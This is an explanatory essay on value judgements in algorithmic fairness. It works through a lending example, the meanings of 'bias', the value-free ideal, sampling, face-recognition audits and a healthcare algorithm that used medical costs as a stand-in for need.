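# Value judgements in AI fairness: what counts as biased data, which disparities are harmful, and who should decide

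## How models learn from records, and how gaps between groups arise

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to use a statistical model to make decisions about people, such as whom a bank should lend to, whom an employer should interview, and which defendants a judge should release before trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats this as the ordinary question of fairness applied to machine learning, and adds that scholars in the field often talk past one another because they have not said what they think fairness requires.

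Researchers in educational testing developed several of the field's statistical criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. The present literature began to grow rapidly in 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings could be true at once, and the dispute was over which one matters for fairness.

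Settling that disagreement requires a normative judgement, which is a judgement about what ought to be the case rather than what is. Technical words like "bias" and "error" make such judgements easy to miss. Finding them requires knowing how a model uses old records to reach a decision about a new person.

### From old cases to a new decision

A lender wants to know which applicants will pay back a loan. Its file on each past borrower holds facts from the time of the application, such as income and credit history, and a record of what happened afterwards. Researchers call the facts from the application features. The outcome the lender wants to predict, here repayment, is the target variable, and its recorded value for one past borrower is the label. Together, the files are the training data.

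Training is a search for a formula that turns features into a number, the score, that fits the labels as closely as possible. In the least squares method, one of the simplest, the computer codes repayment as 1 and non-repayment as 0 and picks the formula with the smallest sum of squared differences between score and label. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that the ideal formula would work like a lookup table that gives, for every combination of features, the share of people with those features who repaid. No lender has enough files to fill in such a table, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. A learning algorithm therefore approximates the table from the cases it has.

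To turn a score into a decision, the lender must set a threshold, approving applicants above it and refusing those below. Where the threshold should be depends on what mistakes cost. *Classification* uses a lending example in which a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns. If the profit on a repaid loan is 1, a loan to someone with repayment probability *p* has an expected gain of *p* and an expected loss of 6(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 6/7, or about 86%, so the lender should set the threshold there. If a default loses only twice what a repaid loan earns, the threshold falls to 2/3. The borrowers' features don't determine which ratio applies, so two lenders with the same model and the same files can refuse different people.

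Training also does not check whether the labels are right. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) explained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that a computer treats its examples as ground truth. If managers rated disabled staff below colleagues who did equally good work, a model trained on those ratings will predict that similar applicants are worse workers.

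Even when labels are accurate, someone has to decide what counts as default, because borrowers differ in how much they eventually repay and how long they take. In the US Federal Reserve data that *Classification* analyses, a person counted as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on a single account, or after acquiring a public record item or a new collection agency account. Under that definition, someone who paid in full four months late counts as a bad risk, just like someone who never paid.

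### Two groups of applicants

The lender now scores 2,000 new applicants, 1,000 each from groups A and B. If given a loan, 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B would repay it. The lender uses the same threshold for everyone and, in both groups, approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives a condition under which any single threshold produces such equal rates. The people who would repay must have the same distribution of scores in group A as in group B, and so must the people who would not.

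| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, refused | 320 | 480 |
| **All approved** | **560** | **440** |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved who repay | 85.7% | 72.7% |

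The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here the share who would repay. The selection rate is the share who receive the favourable decision. Dividing B's selection rate by A's gives 0.786, so for every 100 approvals in group A there are about 79 in group B. (That is just under the 80% mark that comes up in discussions of American discrimination law.)

A "positive" here is a prediction of repayment. The false positive rate is therefore the share of non-repayers whom the model predicts will repay, which is 20% in both groups (80 of 400 in group A and 120 of 600 in group B). The false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the model predicts will not repay, which is also 20% in both groups (120 of 600 in group A and 80 of 400 in group B).

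The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the wrong denominator when it defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone *predicted* to have the trait. For the lender, that calculation gives the share of approvals that go bad, which is 14.3% in group A (80 of 560) and 27.3% in group B (120 of 440). Treating these figures as false positive rates would make a model with equal false positive rates seem to have very unequal ones.

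Predictive parity holds when positive predictions are correct equally often in each group. It fails here, since 85.7% of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with only 72.7% in group B. The lender therefore appears even-handed when judged by error rates, but not when judged by approval rates or predictive parity. A better but still imperfect model would not eliminate all these gaps at once, because the measures conflict mathematically when base rates differ.

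A false positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which outcome counts as positive. When lenders predict default instead of repayment, as many do, an applicant wrongly refused a loan is a false positive. In COMPAS, a false positive is a defendant labelled dangerous who would not have reoffended.

### Where the gap comes from

A disparity is any measured difference between groups in results or errors, with no verdict yet on whether it is wrong. The disparity in approvals is 12 percentage points, and in this example one can say exactly what produces it. With the approval rates of 80% and 20%, the selection rate in either group is

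0.8 × base rate + 0.2 × (1 − base rate) = 0.2 + 0.6 × base rate.

The groups' base rates differ by 20 points, and 0.6 × 20 = 12. The whole gap comes from the difference in repayment.

A more accurate model would therefore widen the gap in selection rates. A flawless predictor would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, lowering the ratio of selection rates from 0.786 to 0.667. A lender that approved applicants at random would have almost no gap but would make many bad loans. Hardt and colleagues object to any definition of fairness that requires equal selection rates, because it would rule out even a model that is never wrong. Their argument is a good one if recorded repayment is the right standard for judging people, but that is often what is in dispute.

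*Classification* analyses real lending data, using Federal Reserve figures from 2003 on about 174,000 people. Under the most profitable thresholds, Asian people who went on to meet the repayment measure would have been twice as likely to pass as Black people who did. Even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates when base rates differ, so such gaps do not prove that anyone built the model carelessly. Carelessness can also cause them, because a formula will mostly fit the majority when a group supplies few training cases and its members differ from the majority in the features that predict repayment.

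Deleting group membership from the files is rarely an effective remedy, because many other features correlate slightly with sex or race, and these correlations add up. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where a person's gender is hard to infer from visits to one website but much easier to infer from the full list. If group membership helped to predict the outcome, a model trained without it will tend to recover the same information from the remaining features.

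A feature that stands in for another quantity in this way is a proxy. Proxies for a protected trait can also be useful for legitimate reasons, so developers can't simply discard them all. Barocas and Selbst describe a company called Evolv, which found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of how soon employees would quit. American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so that distance can also correlate with race. Evolv stopped using it, but other firms did not. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious point at which the correlation with race becomes too strong, or at which relevance to the job is great enough to excuse it. A lender that uses postcodes has the same problem.

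Decisions also affect what later records contain. The table lists 200 people who would have repaid but did not get a loan. A real lender would never learn that they would have repaid, because it only sees how its own borrowers behave. In policing, this kind of error can reinforce itself. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, describes how police send more officers to a district where high crime is forecast. Those officers make more arrests there, and the arrests go into the data for the next forecast.

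None of this shows that models do worse than the people they replace. *Introduction* cites a 2002 study of mortgage lending by Gates, Perry and Zorn, which found that automated underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities.

### What the figures leave unsettled

Two legal concepts apply to cases like the lender's. Both concern protected groups, which are defined by a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. Disparate treatment (direct discrimination in Europe and Britain) means treating people differently because of the protected trait, as a lender would by setting a higher threshold for group B. Disparate impact (indirect discrimination) means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group. Where the law recognises disparate impact, such a rule is unlawful only if it lacks a sufficient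 justification.

The lender in the example applies one threshold to everyone, so its rule appears to raise only the question of disparate impact. Whether the rule is justified depends partly on what caused the gap, and statistics like those in the table cannot reveal the cause. Hardt and colleagues showed this by constructing two imaginary worlds. In one, the best score combines a person's own financial activity with group membership, or with a stand-in for it such as the languages spoken at home. To most people that looks like profiling. In the other, repayment depends on wealth alone, the score uses wealth alone, and the groups differ in wealth. They chose the numbers so that outcomes, group membership and scores are distributed identically in both worlds, which makes every rate calculated from them identical too. Anyone who objects to profiling but accepts the use of wealth would therefore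 need information beyond these rates to judge whether a score is acceptable.

One open question is whether the lender's records are biased. The figure of 400 repayers in group B could be too low because debt collectors reported that group's late payments more diligently. Or it could be correct and reflect decades in which employers paid members of group B less for the same work. Some people would call the records biased in both cases, others only in the first.

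Even accurate records would not show whether the gap is harmful. In 2016 an investigation found that in many US cities white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon replied that it had chosen areas based on cost and efficiency, and that race was not an explicit factor. *Introduction* remarks that there would have been no comparable outcry if the company had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. The racial gap looked like a continuation of the country's history of segregation. In lending, it can be unclear even whether refusing or approving a loan is the harmful choice. Refusals shut out the 80 people in group B who would have repaid, while approvals may leave the 120 who would not repay with debts they cannot manage.

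A further question is who should decide whether the disparity is harmful. The lender chose the target variable and the threshold, but it has a stake in the decision, as do the applicants. In the United States, the federal government changed its position in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, in force from July 21, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state law (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026), so a ratio of 0.786 can still expose a mortgage lender to a federal claim that a credit card company would no longer face. Two organisations sued over the rule on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*,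 2026), and the case is now before a federal court in Massachusetts.

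## What "bias" means, and whether it can be defined without value judgements

Whether the lender's records are biased depends partly on what "biased" means. People who write about algorithms use the word in at least four senses, two of which imply no criticism.

In statistics, an estimation method is biased if its results, averaged over many samples, are too high or too low. Accepting some bias can reduce the typical error. Suppose group B's true repayment rate is 40%, but the lender has only ten old files from the group and knows from national figures that 50% of all borrowers repay. The share of repayers in the ten files is right on average as an estimate, but it typically misses by about 15 percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error). The midpoint between that share and 50% is 5 points too high on average, but it typically misses by only about 9 points. Danks and London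 (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, note that small samples can give engineers a good reason to choose a biased estimator.

In machine learning, inductive bias means the assumptions an algorithm uses to make predictions about new cases from the ones it has. Suppose everyone in the lender's files with a high income also has a long credit history, and everyone with a low income has a short one. A formula that uses only income can then fit the files as well as one that uses only credit history, but the two give different predictions for a new applicant with a high income and no credit history. More files of the same kind would not show which formula predicts better. The algorithm therefore needs some built-in preference between formulas, and a preference that works well in some situations will work badly in others.

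In everyday speech, bias usually means prejudice, a leaning for or against some people that comes from a preconceived opinion. Prejudice is a state of mind, so a psychologist could investigate whether a loan officer is prejudiced against group B without passing moral judgement.

The fourth sense is a moral one. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This can happen even if nobody involved is prejudiced. They sorted such bias by its origin:

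- Pre-existing bias is present in society, or in the designers, before anyone builds the system.
- Technical bias comes from the design itself, for example from a screen too small to show every option.
- Emergent bias appears once people use the system, often because they differ from the users the designers had in mind. Written instructions for people who cannot read are an example.

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, finds these types too coarse for current cases. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a system for allocating road repairs. The app failed to make repairs fairer because smartphones were more common in wealthier neighbourhoods. One could call this pre-existing bias, because the inequality of wealth came first, or technical bias, because the app needed a certain kind of phone, or emergent bias, because the designers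 misjudged who would use it. A more basic limit is that the three types describe only where an unfair result came from. The definition of bias already uses the word "unfairly", so somebody has to decide when a result is unfair.

### The argument that bias presupposes a standard

Danks and London define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, which covers most of these uses. Statistical bias is deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true rate in a population, and moral bias is deviation from a moral norm. *AI biases as asymmetries* uses a narrower definition from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which the standard must be one of symmetry, meaning that certain things must be treated alike. Danks and London's definition fits inductive bias less well, because an algorithm's assumption deviates from a standard only if someone has specified what the algorithm should have assumed.

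For accusations of bias, though, the definition works, and it leads to an argument in four steps.

1. To call data or a model biased is to say that it deviates from a standard.
2. Several standards are available, including the recorded past, the present population, the true outcome and a just society.
3. Nothing in the data determines which of them to use.
4. So a charge of bias rests on a choice of standard, and people who choose differently can disagree about the charge while agreeing on every figure in the data.

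Suppose, for example, that the lender trains its model on its complete records of 2,000 past borrowers, and every label is correct. Group B accounts for 500 of these borrowers, of whom 200 repaid, and for half of today's applicants. Suppose also that 60% of group A's borrowers repaid, and that group B's would have repaid at the same rate if employers had paid both groups the same for the same work.

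| Standard | What it requires | What the files contain | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded past | All past borrowers | All past borrowers | No |
| Present population | 50% of cases from group B | 25% | Yes |
| True outcome | Labels that match what borrowers did | Labels that match | No |
| Just society | 60% of group B repaying | 40% | Yes |

All four verdicts are correct. The last one takes more work because the files alone don't give the figure of 60%. That figure requires an economic estimate of what equal pay would have done, and a moral judgement that unequal pay was an injustice the standard should leave out.

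Danks and London give a real-world example of bias with no moral content. If engineers train a self-driving car only on data from Pittsburgh, the data may represent driving in Pittsburgh perfectly and still be badly biased for a car meant for the whole United States. They also note that, when they wrote, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the general population, but whether either reveals a moral bias depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and why it is the way it is. Danks and London add that a gap is more likely to reflect discrimination where it disadvantages women, because women have historically faced discrimination at work, but they don't rule out unfair obstacles for men in speech pathology.

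Whether a system counts as biased can also depend on how people use it. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then had trouble hiring enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson once supervised an exam that used the same method to divide students among halls, and all but one of the roughly 80 students in the last hall were Asian. But every hall had the same desks and lighting, so nobody was disadvantaged. The rule sorted people by ethnicity in both cases, but only the delayed lessons gave obvious grounds for complaint.

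The four steps establish only that there must be some standard, which may be moral, legal or merely practical. Some writers draw a stronger conclusion than arguments like this support. *Justice After Identity* (2026), for example, states that "every allegation of bias ultimately invokes some conception of justice." But an engineer who says that the Pittsburgh data are biased is invoking the car's intended use, and needs no view about justice. Danks and London conclude that a listener learns very little from the bare accusation, because it leaves out which norm the algorithm deviates from, by how much, and whether the deviation is objectionable all things considered.

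### Charges that leave the standard out

Researchers have often alleged bias without explaining why it is wrong. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed all the papers they could find on bias in natural language processing (software that handles human language), 146 in total, all available before May 2020. They found that 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and that 32% had no apparent moral concern, often treating bias only as something that lowers performance. A third had several motivations.

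Even papers with a clear motivation often measured something other than the harm that motivated them. Twenty-one percent of the papers mentioned allocational harms, which arise when a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many more studied representational harms, such as stereotyping, and some of these justified the work with hypothetical effects on hiring that they did not measure.

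Papers also used the label "racial bias" for different problems. Some applied it to software that associated African American names with unpleasant words, which affects the people a text is about. Others applied it to filters that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets, which affects the people who write them. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

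Recent reviews suggest that many papers on AI bias don't fully explain what they mean by it. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, examined 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a review of work on cultural bias, found a concrete definition in 75% of the papers it reviewed, but clear normative reasoning in only 45%. The reviews used different samples and criteria, so the figures don't show whether the field has improved.

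Leaving the standard out causes practical problems. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares ten bias tests run on the same ten leading language models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias relating to occupations, but their rankings of the models from most to least biased agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The direction of the bias also varied with the task. The models mostly favoured women when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates, but tended to follow male stereotypes when they wrote freely.

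To check whether the tests disagreed because leading models are now too similar to rank, the researchers added six weaker models. Several tests became more internally consistent, but they still did not agree with one another, which suggests that they measure different things. The study was too small to rule out weak agreement between the tests, though it could rule out strong agreement. One of the tests was the researchers' own, but removing it made no difference. A company that wants to buy "the least biased model" would still be wise to decide first which behaviour it cares about.

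### Whether accuracy is a neutral standard

There is a serious objection to the claim that nothing in the data determines the standard. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is biased, and saying so requires no moral or political views. Predictions are meant to be right, so accuracy is the standard inherent in making them. On this view, the "just society" row doesn't belong in the table, because it describes how the world should be, not how good the files are. The lender's model should forecast repayment correctly, and what to do about unequal pay is a separate question for other people.

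Philosophers of science call the general position behind this objection the value-free ideal. On this view, scientists' values may influence which topics they study, but only epistemic values, the ones that help people reach the truth, should influence what they conclude. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known list of these values: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

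Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) applies the debate to machine learning and separates three things people might mean by calling an algorithm value-free. They might mean that human values have no influence on it at all, which is plainly false because social patterns shape the data. They might mean that engineers keep their own values out of the design, which is a question about how engineers behave. Or they might mean that an ideal engineer, immune to commercial pressure and self-interest, could in principle build a useful algorithm without relying on social or ethical values, but Johnson argues that even this is impossible.

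Accuracy alone is probably not enough to define bias, because a model has to be accurate about something, for some population, by some measure. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, discuss universities that predict "student success". That could mean grades, salary after graduation or the respect of fellow students, and a model that is accurate about one may be useless for predicting another.

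Which model is better also depends on how mistakes are measured, and the applicants' records don't show which measure is right. In the lending example from the previous section, the model refused 200 people who would have repaid and approved 200 who would not, so it was wrong about 400 of 2,000 applicants. Suppose a stricter model refuses 450 who would have repaid and approves only 50 who would not. It is wrong about 500 people, so it is less accurate if all mistakes count equally. But if a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, the first model's mistakes cost 200 + 6 × 200 = 1,400 times the profit on one repaid loan, and the stricter model's cost 450 + 6 × 50 = 750 times that profit.

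A defender of accuracy can reply that these choices only specify the question, and that answering it is then a purely factual matter. This seems right. Once the lender has chosen the outcome, the population and the measure, whether its estimates are too low for group B does not depend on anyone's moral views. Whether a clerk recorded late payments incorrectly doesn't either. But the original objection was that no choice was needed, and a defender who replies this way accepts that several are.

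### Inductive risk

Johnson's case against the value-free ideal has two main parts, of which the argument from inductive risk is easier to defend. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

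Johnson gives the example of software that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 70% would be inconvenient but tolerable if the software switched on the lights in an office, but the builder should demand near perfection if it stopped a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The builder therefore cannot judge whether the software is good enough from its error rate alone.

In 1956 Richard Jeffrey discussed the idea that scientists could avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving it to others to act on them. COMPAS, the reoffending tool, seems to work this way. According to its maker's guide for practitioners, it is used only in the first of five steps, assessment, while people do the interpretation and planning. The lender's data scientists could likewise report a score of 86% and let managers set the threshold.

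Rudner had anticipated this argument, and answered that anyone who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey's defenders respond that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a hypothesis. Critics say that human scientists don't work like that in practice. Johnson grants, for the sake of argument, that a computer might come closer to the ideal, but replies that most machine learning programs in use go on to classify new cases, so requiring them to stop at probabilities would exclude most of them.

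That reply concerns how people use algorithms now, so it doesn't rule out that a program which only produces scores could avoid this particular problem. Someone would still have to decide when the scores are reliable enough to release. Johnson also cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings, so the division of labour may be less clear than the guide implies.

The argument from inductive risk shows that builders or users must weigh the consequences of mistakes, but not that those consequences are always moral ones. The six-to-one ratio comes from the lender's accounts, and a lender that cares only about profit could apply it without making a moral judgement. The moral question is whether the lender should also count the harm a wrongful refusal does to the applicant. Johnson similarly sees the dispute over COMPAS as one about the consequences of error. Critics stress the harm of wrongly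 labelling Black defendants dangerous, and defenders say that judges would make more biased decisions without the tool.

### Underdetermination

Johnson's other argument starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of data fits more than one conclusion. The lender's two formulas, one using income and the other credit history, are a small example. The lender needs some basis besides the data for choosing between them, and supporters of the value-free ideal say that epistemic values such as simplicity can provide it.

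Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson denies that anyone can cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones. Kuhn's list of values includes consistency with accepted theories. Longino proposes novelty instead, because accepted theories have often helped to hide women's oppression. If preferring novelty is a social choice, she argues, then so is preferring consistency, since it protects the status quo.

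Johnson also argues that epistemic values absorb the values of the society around them. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research showed that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their systems the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity. She argues that in a society that treated men as the standard case, this preference led researchers to assume one kind of metabolism for everyone.

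The example supports her less than it first appears to, because the recommended dose was wrong for women and a concern for accuracy is enough to reject it. Social values may well explain why researchers overlooked the error for so long, but that doesn't show that recognising it required social values.

In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan tries to reach a similar conclusion without politically loaded examples. She appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result about the limits of learning without assumptions. In outline, she argues that one cannot use accuracy to choose between hypotheses without already assuming something about the problem, and that other epistemic values would need accuracy to justify them. She concludes that non-epistemic values are natural candidates for guiding the choice.

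Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), thinks both arguments reach their conclusions too quickly. The assumptions that fill the gap can come from knowledge of the subject. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a neural network for reading handwritten digits around assumptions they thought were true of images, such as that a shape stays the same when it moves slightly. A sceptic can ask for a deeper justification of all such assumptions, but Sterkenburg points out that moral values could not supply one either, because that would require solving the problem of induction, which asks why the past is a guide to the future at all.

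Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, defend the value-free side more directly. They argue that only epistemic values enter into how automated science systems construct and test hypotheses. One of their examples is Robot Scientist, which proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results. Even if they are right, a lender's model is importantly different because its output leads directly to someone getting or not getting a loan.

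Sterkenburg does not conclude that machine learning is value-free. LeCun's team trained the network to minimize squared error rather than the number of misread digits, because the training method needed a smoother measure of error. Other design choices made the computation manageable. The images came from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, and someone had to judge them representative enough. Knowledge of handwriting did not force any of these decisions. Sterkenburg leaves open whether computational convenience should count as a value as justice does, and doubts that the learning step can be neatly separated from earlier decisions about what to learn. The paper also sets aside inductive risk, though it notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument of this kind.

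### Which judgements builders can avoid

Whoever builds a predictive model has to choose an outcome to predict, examples to learn from, assumptions for going beyond those examples, and a penalty for each kind of mistake. Somebody also has to decide that the model works well enough before anyone relies on it. Data can inform these decisions but not settle them. Builders who copy a standard method or accept their software's default settings are adopting someone else's choices. The claim that building a model requires such choices is narrower than the claim that every part of an algorithm expresses a social value, but it is enough to support the third step of the argument about bias.

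For a system that reads digits, these judgements are mostly technical. They become moral when mistakes affect people whose interests conflict, such as when a lender decides how many applicants who would have repaid to refuse to avoid one default. Other judgements arise only in some uses. A builder has to decide which groups to compare when the system could treat groups differently in a way that matters, and whether to correct for past injustice when the outcome has an unjust history.

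The same model can raise quite different questions in different uses. Suppose minority students at a university face extra difficulties in their first year, and a model accurately predicts that their first-year grades will be lower. Fazelpour and Danks observe that if the university uses these predictions to decide whom to admit, it may shut those students out, though they might have had a better chance if the model had predicted second-year grades instead. If the university uses the same predictions to decide who gets extra support, those students may benefit.

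## Data that misdescribe people: samples, measurements and labels

Claims that data are biased are least controversial when the data are wrong about the people they describe, for example when a file lists a borrower who paid on time as a defaulter. But calling data wrong requires deciding what they were meant to describe, which is sometimes harder than it seems.

### Two meanings of a representative sample

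The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may want a fair sample either to match the population or to contain enough members of each group for a model to be equally reliable for all of them. These aims can conflict when the budget is limited.

Suppose 90% of a country's borrowers belong to group A and 10% to group B. A lender wants to estimate each group's repayment rate, which is really 60% in A and 40% in B, but can check only 1,000 past files. The typical error of each estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the group's true rate and *n* is the number of files checked from that group.

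| Files checked | Typical error for A | Typical error for B | Average over all borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | 1.6 points | 4.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 500 from A, 500 from B | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

The sample that matches the population gives an estimate that is three times less precise for group B than for group A. The even sample is equally precise for both, but it draws half its files from the tenth of borrowers who belong to B, and the estimate for A becomes less precise. The lender could reduce B's error to 1.6 points without making A's estimate less precise by checking 800 more of B's files. Statistics can show what equal accuracy would require, but not whether the lender owes it to group B, or whether group A should accept some loss of precision to achieve it.

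Equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy either. The encyclopedia describes software that predicted people's sex from photographs and was less accurate for women. Some researchers traced this to the use of celebrities in the training data. Famous women wear more makeup than other women, so the software had learned to treat makeup as a sign of being female, and adding more photographs of actresses would not have corrected this.

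### *Gender Shades* and later tests

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known study of such software. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing benchmarks, collections of photographs that researchers use to test systems. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of the US government's IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. They then built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and used it to test three commercial products. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

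The older benchmarks could hide such a gap. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A. (A caption in the paper assigns this figure to Adience, but the totals for skin type only fit IJB-A.) A system that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else would be 97.7% accurate on a test with IJB-A's proportions, but 92% accurate on the parliamentarians, 21.3% of whom were darker-skinned women.

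The new benchmark is useful because it has enough people in each subgroup, though it does not match the population of any country. Choosing the subgroups took judgement. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. Sorting by age might have revealed other gaps.

An auditor also cannot check every possible subgroup, because the samples become too small. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small groups often raise false alarms. If a system is wrong about exactly 10% of people in every group, an auditor who tests 25 people from one group will see an error rate of 20% or more about one time in ten.

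*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex, not software that recognises who they are. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested face recognition, and reported in 2019 that gaps between groups were much larger for false positives, where software matches photographs of two different people, than for false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Searches of an FBI mugshot database produced more false positives for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). Some algorithms did not show this pattern, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. This is evidence that equal treatment need not reduce accuracy, at least for this task.

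*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the gaps remained in NIST's latest results. In November, British police inspectors found that the software police use to search for suspects in stored images was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators also didn't know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian.

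How much a false positive matters depends on the use. In a police search, it can lead to an innocent person's arrest. On a phone, it harms the owner by letting in a stranger who looks like them.

### What a measurement is supposed to measure

Buolamwini and Gebru also found that the companies' documentation for their "gender classification" software did not explain whether it was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. Until someone settles which, it is impossible to tell whether the output is wrong for some people, and no sample could fix this problem.

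In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow vocabulary for such problems from the social sciences. A construct is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. To measure it, they must choose something observable and assume a link between the two.

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the quality being measured hasn't changed. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a test-based measure of effectiveness, and 96 the following year. A teacher's effectiveness is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the scores probably reflected something else.

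A reliable measure can still be consistently wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept and is useful for its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else? |
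| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track some other construct more closely than it should? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it, and is that acceptable? |

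The last aspect is openly a matter of values, and one could object that it doesn't belong on the list. A ruler measures standing height correctly even if a kitchen designer uses the result to put a counter out of a wheelchair user's reach. Jacobs and Wallach, who use this example, follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating consequences as part of validity, partly because measures change what they measure. Schools judged by test scores, for instance, start teaching to the test. But even someone who separates validity from consequences has to admit that the designer needed to know how high the person could reach, and that standing height was a poor proxy for it.

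### Medical costs as a stand-in for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a much more serious case of measuring the wrong thing. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who might need one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

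The researchers studied one widely used tool at a large teaching hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the tool's inputs and scores, as well as each patient's later diagnoses, test results and medical costs. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

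At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same scores.

The tool did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, and it did that about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less, so a tool that predicted costs correctly was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Mistrust of doctors, and doctors'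 own prejudices, may also contribute to the gap.

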